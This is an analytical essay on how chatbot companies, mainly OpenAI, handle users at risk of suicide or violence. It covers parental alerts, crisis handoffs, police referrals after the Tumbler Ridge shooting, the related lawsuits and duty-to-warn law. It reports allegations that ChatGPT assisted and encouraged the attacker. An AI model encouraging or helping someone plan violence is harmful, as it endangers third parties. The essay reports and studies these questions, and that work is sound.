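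Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) describes a weekly email that summarises a teenager's activity. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from using its chatbots (Fortune, 2025). A teenager who gets past that ban by posing as an adult is unlikely to have a parent linked to the account.

| Company | What leads to a message | Who checks it first | How a teenager can avoid it |
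|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating, or an account closed over violence | Trained reviewers, for self-harm and disordered eating | Unlink the accounts, log out or open another account |
| Meta | Signs of possible suicide or self-harm, even if the intent is ambiguous | A person, in every case the software flags | Use an account without supervision |
| Character.AI (2025 tool) | A week passes, whatever the teenager wrote | Nobody | Turn the emails off or open another account |

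Futurism tested the last escape route in the table. Character.AI emailed the parent when a decoy teenager turned off the weekly summaries, but sent no immediate notice when the decoy signed into a new account. A weekly summary would arrive too late for most crises anyway. OpenAI's alerts were also slow at first. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported at their launch that parents should expect them hours after a worrying conversation.

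Meta seems readier than OpenAI to accept false alarms. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) says the company will "err on the side of caution" and alert the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. OpenAI's guidance refers to a *serious* concern, though its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) also argues that a mistaken alert is better than silence. Neither company has published how many alerts it sends or how many are wrong. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports only "encouraging engagement from families".

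### When home is the problem

A low threshold for alerting a parent makes sense if the parent is kind, because a false alarm then leads only to an awkward conversation. But suppose Robin, a fifteen-year-old, writes about suicide because their father hits them. If Robin's account is linked to the father's, the alert goes to him. It doesn't repeat what Robin wrote about the violence, but the father may guess that Robin has told someone and demand the phone. A gay teenager whose parents don't know they are gay may face a similar demand.

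Robin has few options. Unlinking the accounts sends the father a notice. Robin could link to a safer parent instead, but only after unlinking the father, because a teenager can have only one parent or guardian linked at a time. Robin cannot name an aunt or a teacher, because Trusted Contact is only for adult users. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring emergency contacts for teenagers, but with parental oversight, which might give the father a say in the choice.

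Reviewers at OpenAI and Meta read the flagged conversation before any alert goes out, so a reviewer may see what Robin wrote about the violence. OpenAI's guidance on parental controls includes no exception for violence by a parent. Samaritans passes concerns about a child to a safeguarding team. An AI company could do something similar by holding back the alert when a teenager describes violence by the linked parent, and having the model offer a child helpline instead. It could also contact child protection services, but it would need to know where Robin lives.

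Under such an exception, a reviewer may mistake ordinary anger at a parent for evidence of abuse, and a caring parent would then not learn that their child is at risk. The exception should therefore cover only explicit accounts of violence or threats.

### Whether companies call emergency services

In August 2025, OpenAI decided not to refer self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), Altman compared these conversations to talks with a doctor or a lawyer and argued that they deserve the same level of protection. The comparison does not support an absolute rule, since doctors may break confidentiality when a patient is at imminent risk.

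OpenAI could have given stronger practical reasons for not alerting police. It often cannot locate the user, most people it judged to be in immediate danger might not attempt suicide that day, and the prospect of a police visit could stop other users from talking. These reasons are much weaker when a user has given an address and says that an attempt has begun, but OpenAI's stated policy makes no exception for that case.

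OpenAI promised more for teenagers. Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reported that same month that Altman was unclear about which authorities OpenAI might notify or what user data it might share to help them find someone. Two weeks after Altman's post, OpenAI said it was still working out how best to reach emergency services.

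The promise is hardest to keep for teenagers who have not linked their accounts to a parent's. OpenAI has no parent to contact, so under Altman's wording it should contact the authorities whenever harm is imminent, but it may know little about where the teenager is. In its October 2026 guidance, OpenAI tells parents to call emergency services themselves and does not mention doing so itself.

As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that escalated self-harm cases to law enforcement or connected users directly to human support. None seems to have announced a change for adults since then. OpenAI says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service.

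A company could also ask for consent to emergency help in advance. Police1, a US news site for police officers, proposes an optional "safety profile" containing a verified phone number, a home address, emergency contacts and permission to share the user's location when software flags a crisis. The chatbot would still ask before using the profile, then give responders a callback number, a location and a short summary. This would solve most of the problem of locating Dana, and live location would work even in a hotel. But Dana would have to give up anonymity before any crisis, and many people who confide in chatbots are trying to avoid that. Storing the profile on Dana's phone and releasing it only once Dana agrees could reduce this loss of anonymity.

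### Facebook's welfare checks as a precedent

Facebook has tried the approach that OpenAI rejects for adults. In 2017 it began using software to look for signs of suicidal intent in posts and live videos. The software also checked friends' comments for phrases such as "Are you ok?" and moved worrying cases up the queue for human reviewers, who could send the person helpline details or ask local emergency services to do a welfare check.

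In November 2017 Facebook said the software had led to more than 100 welfare checks in a month. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year, or roughly ten a day from more than two billion users. If OpenAI requested help for one in 1,000 of the 1.8 million people a week who may show suicidal planning or intent, it would make about 260 requests a day.

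Facebook's totals do not show how many of these people were about to attempt suicide or what happened to them afterwards. In 2019, the researchers Ian Barnett and John Torous complained that the company had disclosed too little for outsiders to judge the programme, and questioned whether it amounted to medical research without informed consent. Users could not opt out of the scanning. The visits carried the same risks as any other police welfare check.

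Facebook did not use the software in the European Union, where privacy law gives health information special protection. Trusted Contact faces fewer obstacles under privacy law because users opt in, and OpenAI offers it in most countries.

The precedent applies only partly to chatbots. Facebook requires people to use the names they go by in everyday life, and it often knew their friends and rough location, so police had more to work with. It also had evidence from people who knew the user. A friend who comments "Please answer your phone" under a post may have good reason to worry. Nobody else sees Dana's chat, so a reviewer at an AI company has no such comments.

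### From a chatbot to a crisis line

An AI service can connect users to a crisis line without knowing their names or addresses. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT currently offers users local helplines from ThroughLine, which they can message with one click. This is not a warm handoff, because OpenAI does not pass on the conversation and the helpline's staff cannot see the user's account. The separation protects users' privacy, but they have to explain everything again to a stranger.

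Research reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to help. All 17 chatbots in the study by Nepal and colleagues did make a referral, but every conversation in that study began with an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts.

The Jed Foundation, which works to prevent suicide among young people, asks companies in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* for a real warm handoff to services such as Crisis Text Line or 988. The best evidence for this comes from clinics. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research which found that warm handoffs were significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. In those handoffs, one human provider introduced the patient to another, and people may not trust a chatbot's introduction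 as much.

Suppose a user, Dana, agrees to talk to a counsellor. The chatbot could open a channel to the crisis line in the same window and draft a two-sentence summary, which Dana can edit or delete before it goes to the counsellor. The chatbot could keep talking to Dana until the counsellor answers, then withdraw.

The technical design of a transfer affects whether the crisis line can help locate the user. When someone uses 988's web chat, the counsellor can give their IP address to 911 operators. If OpenAI relayed the messages through its own servers, the crisis line might see only OpenAI's address. OpenAI could forward Dana's IP address, but that might help the police find Dana. Before the transfer, the chatbot should tell Dana that it will share the address and that 988 may send help without consent. Some users will then refuse. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide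 and Self-Harm Today* lists effective handoffs as an unsolved problem, especially for users who would rather keep talking to the AI.

Crisis lines would also need enough counsellors to answer. If one in ten of the 1.8 million users accepted a handoff each week, crisis lines worldwide would receive 180,000 extra conversations, more than ten times the average weekly calls to Australia's Lifeline in 2014. At 20 minutes each, these would take 60,000 hours, or 3,000 counsellors each talking for 20 hours a week. The true number could be much lower, because some of these people would have contacted a line anyway and many would decline.

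OpenAI warns users that helplines can be busy and advises them to keep trying, but someone who has just found the courage to accept help may not try again. A company that wants to offer handoffs should therefore first agree with crisis lines on how many users it will send, help pay for the extra counsellors, and start with the users who seem to be in most danger. Until a counsellor is free, the chatbot should keep talking with the user and tell them how long the wait is likely to be.

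## When services report users who may hurt others

OpenAI reports users to the police if they seem about to hurt someone else, and it does not need their consent. It does not refer suicidal users to the police. Its staff have to decide how serious and how imminent the danger to others is. In June 2025, the company decided that one user did not meet its standard for reporting. About eight months later, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

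### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account for extensive activity describing scenarios of gun violence, according to Mother Jones (2026). Employees debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders concluded that the case did not show a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and OpenAI banned the account without reporting it.

The user then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising people who return after a ban, but it did not recognise this user. On 10 February 2026 the user killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, and died the same day. Another 27 people were wounded, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

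OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, according to iNFOnews.ca's *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack*. OpenAI found the second account later, once the attacker's name was public, and gave that to the police too.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. The letter said that human reviewers had considered in June whether to refer the account, and that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

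### What knowing the attacker's identity could have changed

A verified name would probably not have led OpenAI to call the police in June 2025, because its stated reason for not calling concerned what the user had written, not the user's identity.

If OpenAI had reported the user, the police would have had far longer to find them than an ambulance crew has to find someone like Dana. Tracing an IP address through an internet provider can take too long when a person may die before morning, but not when an attack is months away. In a US case that began in 2023, the FBI used an IP address to identify a man who had used a debt collector's chatbot to threaten its staff.

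A name also lets police check earlier calls to an address, court orders and firearms records, none of which an AI company can see. Those records might have given officers a strong case for acting on the disturbing chats, or less reason to worry. British Columbia argues that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. That is possible, but officers might also have visited in June, found no crime and left, and the user may not yet have had a plan.

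Knowing the user's identity would have mattered most for the second account. OpenAI found that account only after the user's name became public, which suggests that the name helped connect it to the first. A company that verified every user's identity could refuse to let a banned person back in. However, it would have to identify more than a billion people to stop a small number of them, and a banned user could still borrow a friend's login or use another chatbot.

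A less intrusive method would extend the anonymous proofs of age described earlier. A trusted issuer could give each person a credential that always produces the same code for ChatGPT and a different code for every other service. OpenAI could then ban someone from opening new accounts with that code without learning their name. The police could not identify anyone from the code alone, so this would help enforce bans but not make referrals.

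### What a ban does

When OpenAI bans someone for violence, it may disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Users can appeal. A ban quickly stops a dangerous person from getting help from the model, at least on that account.

It also means the company can lose track of the person. If they return under a new email address, a reviewer who reads an ambiguous message from the new account does not know that OpenAI has already banned its author for violent content. If OpenAI bans someone without referring them to the police, it may no longer be monitoring them, and the police do not know what they wrote. This seems to have happened in Tumbler Ridge.

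The company could instead leave the account open and watch it closely, but it would then be knowingly serving someone who might be planning an attack. That would be very hard to defend if the person went on to kill someone. Even so, whenever a company thinks an account is dangerous enough to ban for violence, it should at least ask whether anyone else needs to know.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a milder measure. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). A pause preserves the account's history, so reviewers can still use it when the user comes back. But the user may not wait for the pause to end, and once the chat is over, the model can no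 longer try to calm them down.

### How OpenAI's threshold changed

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria "several months ago", with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. The April 2026 post on community safety describes the same approach.

| | June 2025 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies a referral | Credible and imminent planning | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
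| Target, means and timing | Apparently carried more weight | The user does not have to mention them |
| Help with difficult cases | None described | Mental health and behavioural experts |
| The Tumbler Ridge account | Banned but not referred | OpenAI says it would refer it |

The change from "planning" to "risk" matters because people rarely write out a complete plan. Someone may repeatedly describe killing classmates without giving a date. Under the new criteria, reviewers can treat that as a danger even without a complete plan.

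OpenAI still uses the word "imminent", which is hard to reconcile with its statement that it would now refer this account, because the attack came about eight months after the ban. Either its reviewers would now see signs of urgency that the company did not see in 2025, or "imminent" has come to cover dangers with no clear date. OpenAI has not published the structured criteria its investigators use, so outsiders cannot tell which. It also already knew what the user had done when it said it would refer the account, so nobody can test that judgement.

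Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer questions about exactly when it changed its criteria for referring accounts to police. If "several months ago" is accurate, the new criteria were in place before the attack. OpenAI could have used them to recheck accounts it had recently banned for violence, and it says it would have referred the shooter's account under them. A company that lowers its threshold for referral should recheck its old bans, starting with the most serious.

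Other companies describe their rules in more general terms. Meta says in its community standards that it works with law enforcement when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm. Google's policy on government requests allows it to disclose data to prevent a death or serious physical harm, and the privacy policies of Anthropic and xAI have broad clauses about protecting people's safety. These policies allow the companies to refer a user to the police, but users can't learn from them what would lead to a referral.

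### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is about one for every six million of its weekly users. Rijo, who examined the announcement, lists what it left out:

- which countries and agencies received the referrals
- how many concerned a threat to a particular person and how many a broader plot
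- how many led to arrests or charges
- how the total compares with earlier quarters
- how many users or conversations OpenAI drew them from

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had banned or paused, or how many chats it had ended. Without the number of bans, outsiders can't work out how often OpenAI bans a user for violence without referring them to law enforcement.

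OpenAI received 28 emergency requests for data from authorities in the first half of 2026, or about 14 a quarter, so it now seems to refer users to the police far more often than the police ask it for data in an emergency. In the same six months, it made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation. Those reports usually concern material that is illegal in itself, so reviewers don't have to predict what a user will do next. Predicting violence is much harder than identifying such material, which is one reason to expect fewer referrals to the police.

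OpenAI wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to news reports of two cases. In one, police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of discussing, over two months, plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

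His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission is serious, because the replies could show that the messages were part of a story, that ChatGPT had tried to dissuade him, or that it had encouraged him. A company that refers someone should send the police enough of the conversation to judge what the messages meant.

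Judging by the dates in the Brazilian case, the arrest also happened in June, before the quarter OpenAI was reporting on. The other case began with messages written in March. So neither case seems to be one of the 200.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, but the company has not committed to publishing outcomes or error rates. The most useful numbers would be how many referrals police considered unfounded, how many led police to a real danger, and how many known attackers had used ChatGPT without being referred.

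### The Florida case

The second case comes from Florida, where in March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT about his former girlfriend, "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month" (Berrien, *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*). He had recorded her hobbies and the places she went, and described how he would confront her. He also claimed to have bought guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none, according to 박's (2026) article for the South Korean news site iNews24, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

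Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes how OpenAI detected the man's conversations, reviewed them and reported him to the FBI. The FBI passed the information to investigators in Florida, who opened a case that led to his arrest. They did not have to rely on the chats alone, because he had also been harassing his ex-girlfriend with repeated calls and texts.

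He was released on $100,000 bond and lost his job. In August he pleaded guilty in Palm Beach County, according to *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026), a report by the local outlet BocaNewsNow. The three charges included aggravated stalking and making written threats to kill. Under the plea deal he avoided prison and a felony record. The court gave him eight years' probation, ordered him to wear an electronic monitor for two of them and banned him from contacting the woman.

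This case is good evidence that a referral can reach the right people in time to act, even when it passes through two agencies. The referral also gave the woman protection she could not have arranged herself, since she could not see what he was telling ChatGPT. It is impossible to know whether it saved her life, because he may never have carried out the threat.

The case is a poor test of the looser criteria, which are meant for users who don't give details such as a target, a deadline or the means. The man named a target and a deadline and claimed to have the means, so he would probably have met the stricter standard of June 2025 as well.

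He had also written that he would kill himself afterwards. Because he threatened someone else, he lost the privacy that OpenAI gives to suicidal users who don't threaten others. Officers who respond to a report like this need to know that they may be meeting someone in a suicidal crisis.

### Whether the threshold should be lower

Supporters of a lower threshold can argue that a needless police visit is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous, but eight people died in Tumbler Ridge after OpenAI saw warning signs and did not report them. Opponents can reply that the danger is clearer in hindsight. In June 2025, the attacker's account may have looked much like many others whose owners never hurt anyone, and OpenAI has not said how many such accounts there were.

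A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *p* be the chance that a referred user would otherwise attack someone, and *r* the chance that a police visit prevents it. Let *B* be the number of needless visits that would be worth accepting to prevent one attack. A referral does more good than harm when:

p × r × B > 1 − p

or, rearranged:

p > 1 ÷ (1 + rB)

Suppose that preventing one attack is worth 1,000 needless visits. If a visit prevents one planned attack in five, a referral is justified when the user has at least a 0.5% chance of attacking. If a visit prevents only one in fifty, the chance must be at least 4.8%. In the invented example used earlier to explain false alarms, 0.7% of the cases left after human review were real. Referring all of them would be justified at the one-in-five rate but not at the one-in-fifty rate. Nobody has measured *r*, the share of planned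 attacks that a visit prevents, so people who agree about the value of a life could still disagree about the threshold.

Anonymity reduces the total good that referrals to the police do, but it doesn't greatly change which ones are worth making. If the police can't find the user, a referral prevents nothing, but it also disturbs nobody unless a poor lead sends officers to the wrong home.

Critics have a strong case against the calculation's assumption that every needless visit is equally harmful. Many people who write violent fantasies are young, distressed or both. A police visit may frighten them and could make a volatile situation worse.

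A report does not have to lead to an armed visit. Some cases could go to officers who work with mental health staff, or to a team that assesses threats to a school. But the company doesn't control what the police do with the data, and a worldwide service cannot know which of the thousands of local forces have such teams. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, which should at least let OpenAI ask before an emergency whether they have these teams and how they would handle a report.

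Another alternative is to tell the family. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. This may be the gentlest option for a teenager who is mostly angry and unhappy, but it is a poor substitute for the police when relatives may be in danger, as in Tumbler Ridge, where two of the people killed were the attacker's relatives.

Critics also warn that people will move to services that nobody monitors, such as encrypted chatbots and open-weight models. A company that reports users too readily could therefore drive away the people it most wants to notice, along with many harmless users who dislike being watched.

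The known cases give some reason to doubt that reporting would drive many users away from monitored services. The Tumbler Ridge attacker returned to ChatGPT even after a ban, and the man in Florida kept describing his plan even though OpenAI had said publicly months earlier that it might report such threats. But cases like these come to light only because the person stayed on a monitored service, so the evidence leaves out anyone who left. More publicity about arrests could also persuade others to leave.

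British Columbia's premier, David Eby, makes a different argument, that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". He wants one minimum standard for all of Canada. Companies do have mixed motives, since each report may drive users away and each missed attack may bring a lawsuit. That is a reason for someone else to set or check the threshold, but it does not show that the threshold should be lower. A regulator that feared blame for the next attack might set it too low.

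For now, the most defensible course is probably to keep a strict standard for sending a user's data to the police but examine the cases just below it much more closely. The 200 referrals a quarter are few enough that OpenAI could investigate several times as many people in depth without sending officers to any more homes. It could do this without knowing every user's name, by rechecking banned users, looking for second accounts and asking outside experts about patterns of violent talk that mention no date.

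### The lawsuits

Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and surviving students and teachers filed another 30 in early September. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI was negligent because it did not report the attacker's chats to the police. Those who sued in September also accuse it of giving the attacker "substantial assistance and encouragement", an allegation that covers ChatGPT's replies as well as the failure to report.

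British Columbia filed its own suit in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral to the RCMP and that the company's leaders rejected the advice (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It also alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when its protections were inadequate and unenforced. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI deactivated the first account without permanently blocking the user. The province wants damages for the cost of recovery and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

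No court had tested these allegations when the province sued. OpenAI called the attack "an unspeakable tragedy" and said it remained committed to working with governments and the police. It has maintained that the account did not meet its threshold at the time.

The parties also disagree about where to hold the trials. In mid-September OpenAI asked the US court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims. It argued that British Columbia's courts were better placed to hear them because the case involves the province's police, schools, mental health care and firearms rules, and most of the witnesses are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI had decided in California not to report. Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian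 Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

Much may depend on the chats, which Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give the province. Days later, a Mother Jones investigation of the chats found that the attacker had talked to ChatGPT about mass violence for months before the attack, according to Harrison Dupré. If some of those conversations took place on the second account, OpenAI either failed to detect them or did not connect them with the user it had already banned. The courts would still have to decide whether a company in that position owed the victims a warning.

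## Whether the law should require AI companies to warn

According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a University of Minnesota law journal, OpenAI broke no Canadian law when it did not report the Tumbler Ridge user, and would have broken no US law if the user had lived in the US. But courts can find a company negligent even if no statute required it to act. The best-known precedent involves a therapist who knew his patient's identity. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls it uncertain whether OpenAI had a duty to report under current law.

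### What the Tarasoff court decided

A duty to warn is a legal obligation to alert a potential victim or the authorities to a threatened harm. The leading US case is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In 1969 a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her.

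The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit the patient to hospital. Officers detained him briefly, decided he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from the woman. The head of psychiatry then ordered staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned the woman or her parents, and the patient killed her about two months after the threat.

Her parents sued, and a lower court dismissed the case. The supreme court therefore had to decide only whether the alleged facts could support a claim, and it held that they could. If a therapist concludes that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, or should have concluded it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. A 1974 ruling in the same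 case had imposed only a duty to warn, according to *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*.

The therapists had already told the police, but the woman's parents could still sue because nobody had warned her. One judge, who agreed with the result, doubted that the law should require more than telling the police. If courts applied the majority's rule to AI companies, telling the police might not always be enough.

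### Applying the ruling to a chatbot company

People normally have no legal duty to control someone else's behaviour or to warn those it endangers. The court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with their patients. The campus officers also knew about the threat but owed the woman no warning because they had no such relationship with her or the patient.

An AI company could argue that it resembles the officers more than the psychologist, because it comes across threats but has not agreed to treat anyone. Plaintiffs could reply that some people confide in a chatbot for months, that the company's staff read flagged conversations, and that it can close the account. Their argument would be strongest against an app that offers a "Therapist" character and weakest if a logged-out user writes only once. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer to know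 less about its users.

Plaintiffs may not need to prove a special relationship if the company's own product added to the danger. The court's exception concerns harm threatened by someone else, but everyone has a general duty not to endanger others by their own conduct. Some of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on this duty when they allege that ChatGPT assisted the attacker.

The danger must also be foreseeable. Professional bodies including the American Psychiatric Association told the court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The court answered that therapists need only use the skill normal in their profession, and that the risk of unnecessary warnings was "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save.

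A duty to warn would be a much greater burden for a company with 1.2 billion weekly users than for a therapist with a few dozen patients. There is also no established profession of chat reviewers whose normal skill courts could use as a standard.

The judge who wrote separately would have limited the duty to therapists who actually predicted violence. Under that rule, OpenAI could point out that it had found no credible and imminent risk in June 2025. British Columbia could answer with its allegation that the company's review team had recommended a referral. Under the majority's rule, a court would also ask what competent reviewers should have concluded.

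The psychologist could identify the victim because he knew the patient. An AI company often can't identify the person an anonymous user threatens. If a user threatens "my ex", for example, the company may not be able to tell who that is without knowing who the user is.

| | Victim identifiable | Victim not identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| **User identified** | The company can warn the victim and tell the police whom to look for | The company can tell the police whom to look for |
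| **User not identified** | The company can warn the victim that an unknown person has made a threat | The company can give the police only the conversation and connection data |

A warning can be useful even when the company doesn't know who the user is. Someone who learns that an anonymous user has named them and described their walk to work may know at once who that user is.

California's courts have been unwilling to extend the duty to threats that don't identify a victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one. He killed a child within a day of his release. The state's supreme court held that the county had no duty to warn local families. A user who writes about attacking an unnamed school would present a similar problem.

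A footnote in *Tarasoff* adds that it may be unreasonable to expect a therapist to question a patient or investigate to identify the victim. By analogy, a company with a duty to warn might have to use data it already had, but it would not have to identify all its users in advance.

*Tarasoff* concerns violence against other people. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend it to a psychiatrist who had not warned a patient's parents that she might kill herself. *Tarasoff* therefore gives little support to a duty to report someone like Dana.

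### Whether duty-to-warn laws prevent killings

The defendants in *Tarasoff* argued that patients would be less open if therapists could reveal what they said. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) tested whether laws based on the ruling had increased homicides.

US states adopted these laws at different times and in different forms, and only some made warnings mandatory. Edwards used a fixed-effects model, which compares changes in states that adopted a law with changes over the same years in states that did not. It allows for lasting differences between states and for trends that affect the whole country. The study found that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5%, which implies a typical rate of about 8, presumably per 100,000 people a year:

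0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8

Edwards suggests that the laws lead some patients to forgo treatment that would have prevented violence. Therapists might also avoid patients who seem dangerous, since treating them now carries a legal risk.

The estimate is surprisingly large. A duty-to-warn law directly affects only people who might talk to a therapist about hurting someone, and many of them have probably never heard of the law. For it to raise total homicides by 5%, these people would have to commit a considerable share of all homicides.

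Timing could also have distorted the result. Many states adopted their laws in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the crack trade was driving up homicides in some states much more than in others. If a model removes only nationwide trends, a local surge can look like an effect of the law. More recent statistical work has shown that such models can also give misleading results when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years.

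Edwards reports that the finding held up under different versions of the model and falsification tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. An earlier version of the study, in Edwards's thesis *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, also looked separately at homicides in which the killer was not a stranger to the victim, which warnings to identifiable victims should affect most. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but the study mainly measured homicides, not whether patients avoided treatment, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

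The finding may not carry over to chatbots, because a patient who avoids therapy loses a trained person's help, whereas a chatbot might have either calmed or encouraged the violent thoughts that a user hides from it. The study is still a good reason not to assume that a reporting duty can only save lives. The estimate concerns laws that require warnings, so it is not an argument against allowing companies to warn.

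### What US law permits and what it requires

US law already allows warnings in an emergency. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers of electronic communications from giving customers' data to the government. But as Van Dort explains, it allows disclosure if a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury to "any person" requires it without delay. That person can be the user, so the exception would also let OpenAI report someone at risk of suicide, though OpenAI's own policy is not to.

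The exception covers only disclosure to a government body, so a company that wanted to send the content of a threat directly to the intended victim, as *Tarasoff* might require, would need another legal basis. Courts have not settled how far the Act applies to conversations with a chatbot. If it does not apply, it would not prohibit the disclosure.

Providers that learn of child sexual abuse material must report it to a national clearing house as soon as reasonably possible, and the largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure. Providers do not have to search for the material, monitor accounts or find out who their users are.

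### When a company's search becomes the government's

If Congress ordered AI companies to search every conversation for threats, the resulting evidence might be unusable. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. When OpenAI chooses to scan its users' chats and reports a threat to the police, a court will normally treat the scan as a private search, which requires no warrant.

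The government cannot avoid the Fourth Amendment by making a company search on its behalf. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. The court upheld the tests because of the railways' special safety needs, but a law that made AI companies scan everyone's conversations for signs of crime would be harder to justify. A defendant could ask a judge to exclude the chats, and perhaps also the evidence police found because of them, so the mandate could make it harder to convict people who planned attacks.

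Courts have mostly rejected this argument when companies find child abuse images, partly because the law requires companies to report the images but not to search for them. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), however, a federal appeals court held that the national clearing house that receives the reports was itself a government body or its agent. The court also held that the clearing house had carried out its own search by opening an email that the provider's software had flagged but nobody at the company had read.

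Van Dort proposes a similar tipline for threats, where experts would decide which cases go to the police. If those experts read parts of a conversation that the company's staff had not read, a defendant could raise the same objection.

The government could reply that users give up their right to privacy by typing their thoughts into a company's product, or that the police need no warrant in an emergency. Courts have not settled how the privacy argument applies to chatbots. The emergency argument fits a single explicit threat much better than it fits scanning everyone's chats.

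Section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms provides a comparable protection. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how proposed legislation may affect Charter rights, describes section 8 as protecting against unreasonable state intrusion on privacy.

### The European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows but does not require a company to disclose personal data when necessary to protect the "vital interests" of the user or someone else. In practice, this mostly means saving a life.

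The rules are stricter for health information, which a conversation about suicide will often contain. For this information, a company can rely on vital interests only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. If Dana has lost consciousness, a company could probably use this ground to share Dana's messages with an ambulance service, but it would need a different ground if Dana is awake and refuses.

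Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If the service does not know which country is involved, it can inform the authorities in the EU country where it is based, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

Van Dort cites this duty as a precedent for a broader US law. The precedent is imperfect because Article 18 applies to services that store information for their users, and it is unclear how far that includes a private exchange with a chatbot. The duty also concerns crimes, so it would not normally cover a user who is a danger only to themselves.

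### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act in June 2026, four months after the attack in Tumbler Ridge. The bill, House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), would create a regulator called the Digital Safety Commission and place duties on large chatbot services. It would not require these services to report users to the police.

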